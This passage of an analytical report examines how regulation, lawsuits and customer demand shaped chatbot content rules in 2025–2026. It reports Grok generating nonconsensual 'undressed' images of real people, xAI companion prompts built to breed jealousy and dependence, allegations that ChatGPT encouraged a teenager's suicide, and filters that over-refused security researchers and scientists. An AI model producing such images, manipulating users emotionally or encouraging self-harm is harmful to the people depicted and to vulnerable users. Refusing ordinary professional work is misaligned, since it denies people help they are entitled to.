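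xAI restricted Grok's public posts much more than its private output. This may reflect where regulators had the most power. Ofcom was investigating X's duties as a platform, and in February it set out limits on how the UK's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots (Ofcom, 2026). In the US, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. But Reuters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex, and the law may not cover a picture of someone in a bikini.

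Laws already in force had not prevented the scandal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks its services create, yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The refusals by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama suggest that a company could prevent this behaviour without first facing an investigation.

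By 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided its case. Ofcom's investigation entered its decision phase in October, when the regulator also disclosed new restrictions on Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For most of the year, therefore, the pressure on xAI came from possible penalties and lost market access rather than from a final ruling by either regulator.

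The EU's ban on "nudifier" tools came afterwards, and the Grok scandal helped produce it. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't contain a ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. EU governments and the European Parliament added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026. Lawmakers had been pushing for a ban since the scandal, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

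The EU ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover (Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). It can also apply to general chatbots. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban covers any system whose lack of effective safeguards makes such images foreseeable and reproducible. The ban is too recent to explain any change in 2025 or 2026, except perhaps changes companies made shortly beforehand to prepare for it.

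### Rules to protect minors

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. It requires operators to have a protocol for dealing with suicide and self-harm, and to take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from users they know to be minors.

The legislature passed the bill in September 2025, and the governor signed it on 13 October. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model on mental health ten days before the signing, and it published its principles for teenage users two weeks before the law took effect. A company might have acted on roughly those dates either to prepare for the law or to respond to lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, so the dates alone can't separate the two explanations.

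Rules on age checks have had a more visible effect, but mostly on platforms rather than models. The UK's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective age assurance" to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom found that some X users who had not verified their age could still see it. X then changed its systems to block them, but this did not govern what Grok would write.

Rules on age checks made adult mode riskier for OpenAI to launch. The company's age-prediction system mistook some underage users for adults, which a regulator might not accept for a service offering erotica. But reports of the decision to shelve the feature attributed it mainly to investors and staff, so regulation is at most a plausible contributor. The rules also don't forbid erotica for adults, so they can't by themselves explain why adults never got the feature.

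### Lawsuits over suicides

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from one of the groups representing the family, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours. Megan Garcia was already suing Google and the companion-app company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son (Fortune, 2025).

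OpenAI published a blog post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocked content and how easily users could reach emergency services (Watwe (2025), in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it (Bloomberg Law (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*).

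OpenAI released the mental health update to GPT-5 Instant 38 days after the Raines sued, but it had started some of the work earlier. On 4 August, three weeks before the suit, OpenAI said that more than 90 doctors had helped it develop ways to evaluate difficult conversations, and it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusions and emotional dependence. The suit may still have sped up or broadened the work.

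OpenAI's scores fit this reading. The update improved them most on delusions and emotional reliance, the two problems OpenAI had acknowledged in early August, and less on self-harm, the subject of the Raine case.

The form of the change also doesn't closely match the plaintiffs' complaint. According to Fortune, the Raines alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but had not ended them. A company concerned only with liability might have made ChatGPT end them. OpenAI instead trained it to keep talking with care and point users towards help, which is closer to what its clinical advisers recommended.

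In December 2025, the estate of a woman killed in Connecticut brought the first case linking a chatbot to a homicide. The estate sought damages and an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards in ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, a San Francisco court joined another family's suit, over a suicide, with similar cases, according to the Tech Justice Law Project.

ChatGPT's self-harm scores got worse with some releases in 2026 and better with others, even as lawsuits accumulated. If lawsuits were the main force behind its behaviour, the scores should have kept improving. Litigation can explain why OpenAI paid more attention to self-harm, but not which releases scored well.

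### What users wanted

The best evidence that a company loosened its rules to attract users concerns xAI. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. From spring 2025, Musk promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. To make Grok more popular, xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material and released flirtatious companion characters.

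xAI also loosened its rules for training data. It had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed content, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, but it had changed that practice by summer 2025. One worker on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was acceptable, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. The behaviour was therefore months old when it became a scandal, and the integration with X made it far more common and public.

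xAI instructed Ani, one of its companions, to expect a user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. It instructed another companion to leave users "wanting more right now". These instructions are unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive because xAI wrote them for the model, not the public.

The strategy may have worked, at least for a while. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January 2026 than in the same part of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. But the scandal itself brought Grok a great deal of publicity, so the increase doesn't show how many people came for sexual images. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people stayed.

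Two recent xAI employees estimated that well over half of Grok's traffic involved pornography, adult role-play or similar material, according to a later article in The Information quoted by the blogger Gruber (2026). Even Grok's coding model received many such requests, apparently because it was cheaper, and staff were unhappy about the reliance on adult content (Herald Business). The estimate comes from two people and measures traffic, not revenue. A user who makes hundreds of images on a free account adds a lot of traffic but no subscription income.

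Grok allowed adult content, but *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, June 2026) reported that its adoption still trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's. An analyst had attributed 71% of the value of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to AI. This gives the company a strong incentive to show growth, but its rivals had grown larger with stricter rules on sexual content.

OpenAI justified its erotica plan with the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults". Altman also said that the existing restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people, which is effectively an appeal to customer demand. Competition with Grok is another reasonable guess, since xAI had released its companions a few months before Altman's announcement in October 2025. But OpenAI had already relaxed its written rules on erotica that February, before the companions existed. Investors' objections later helped to stop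 adult mode, despite the prospect of more users.

Professional customers had a more lasting effect. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response to security researchers' complaints about refusals, and the model completed far more of their advanced requests than its predecessor. This is the best-documented case of customer demand reducing refusals, because OpenAI both acknowledged the complaints and measured the difference.

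In biology, Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's filter in August 2026 after two months of complaints from scientists and other users. It had admitted at launch that the filter was too strict, so the complaints may only have hastened the change. The update did little for professional researchers, so Anthropic seems to have met the demand where the risk was lowest.

Some customers, such as schools and employers, may also prefer a more cautious chatbot that won't write erotica or insults. Such preferences could have contributed to stricter handling of hate or harassment, but there are no usage or sales figures to show that they did.

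### The pressures beside the categories

In the table, "documented" means a company's statements or internal records link the pressure to the change. "Plausible" means the timing and motive fit, but other causes fit too. "Unsupported" means the evidence shows no link or the dates make one unlikely.

| Category | Law and regulators | Lawsuits | Customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Plausible for Gemini 3; unsupported for o1 and Claude Opus 4 | Unsupported | Plausible for the looser filter on Fable 5 |
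| Cybercrime | Plausible for OpenAI's new safeguards | Unsupported | Documented for looser access for vetted researchers |
| Sexual text for adults | Plausible for the delays to adult mode | Unsupported | Documented for xAI's loosening and OpenAI's abandoned plan |
| Sexual images of real people | Documented for xAI's restrictions in January 2026 | Unsupported | Documented for xAI's earlier loosening |
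| Self-harm | Plausible, through SB 243 | Plausible for the pace of OpenAI's work in late 2025 | Unsupported |
| Hate | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Fraud | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Political questions, Chinese models | Plausible | Unsupported | Unsupported |
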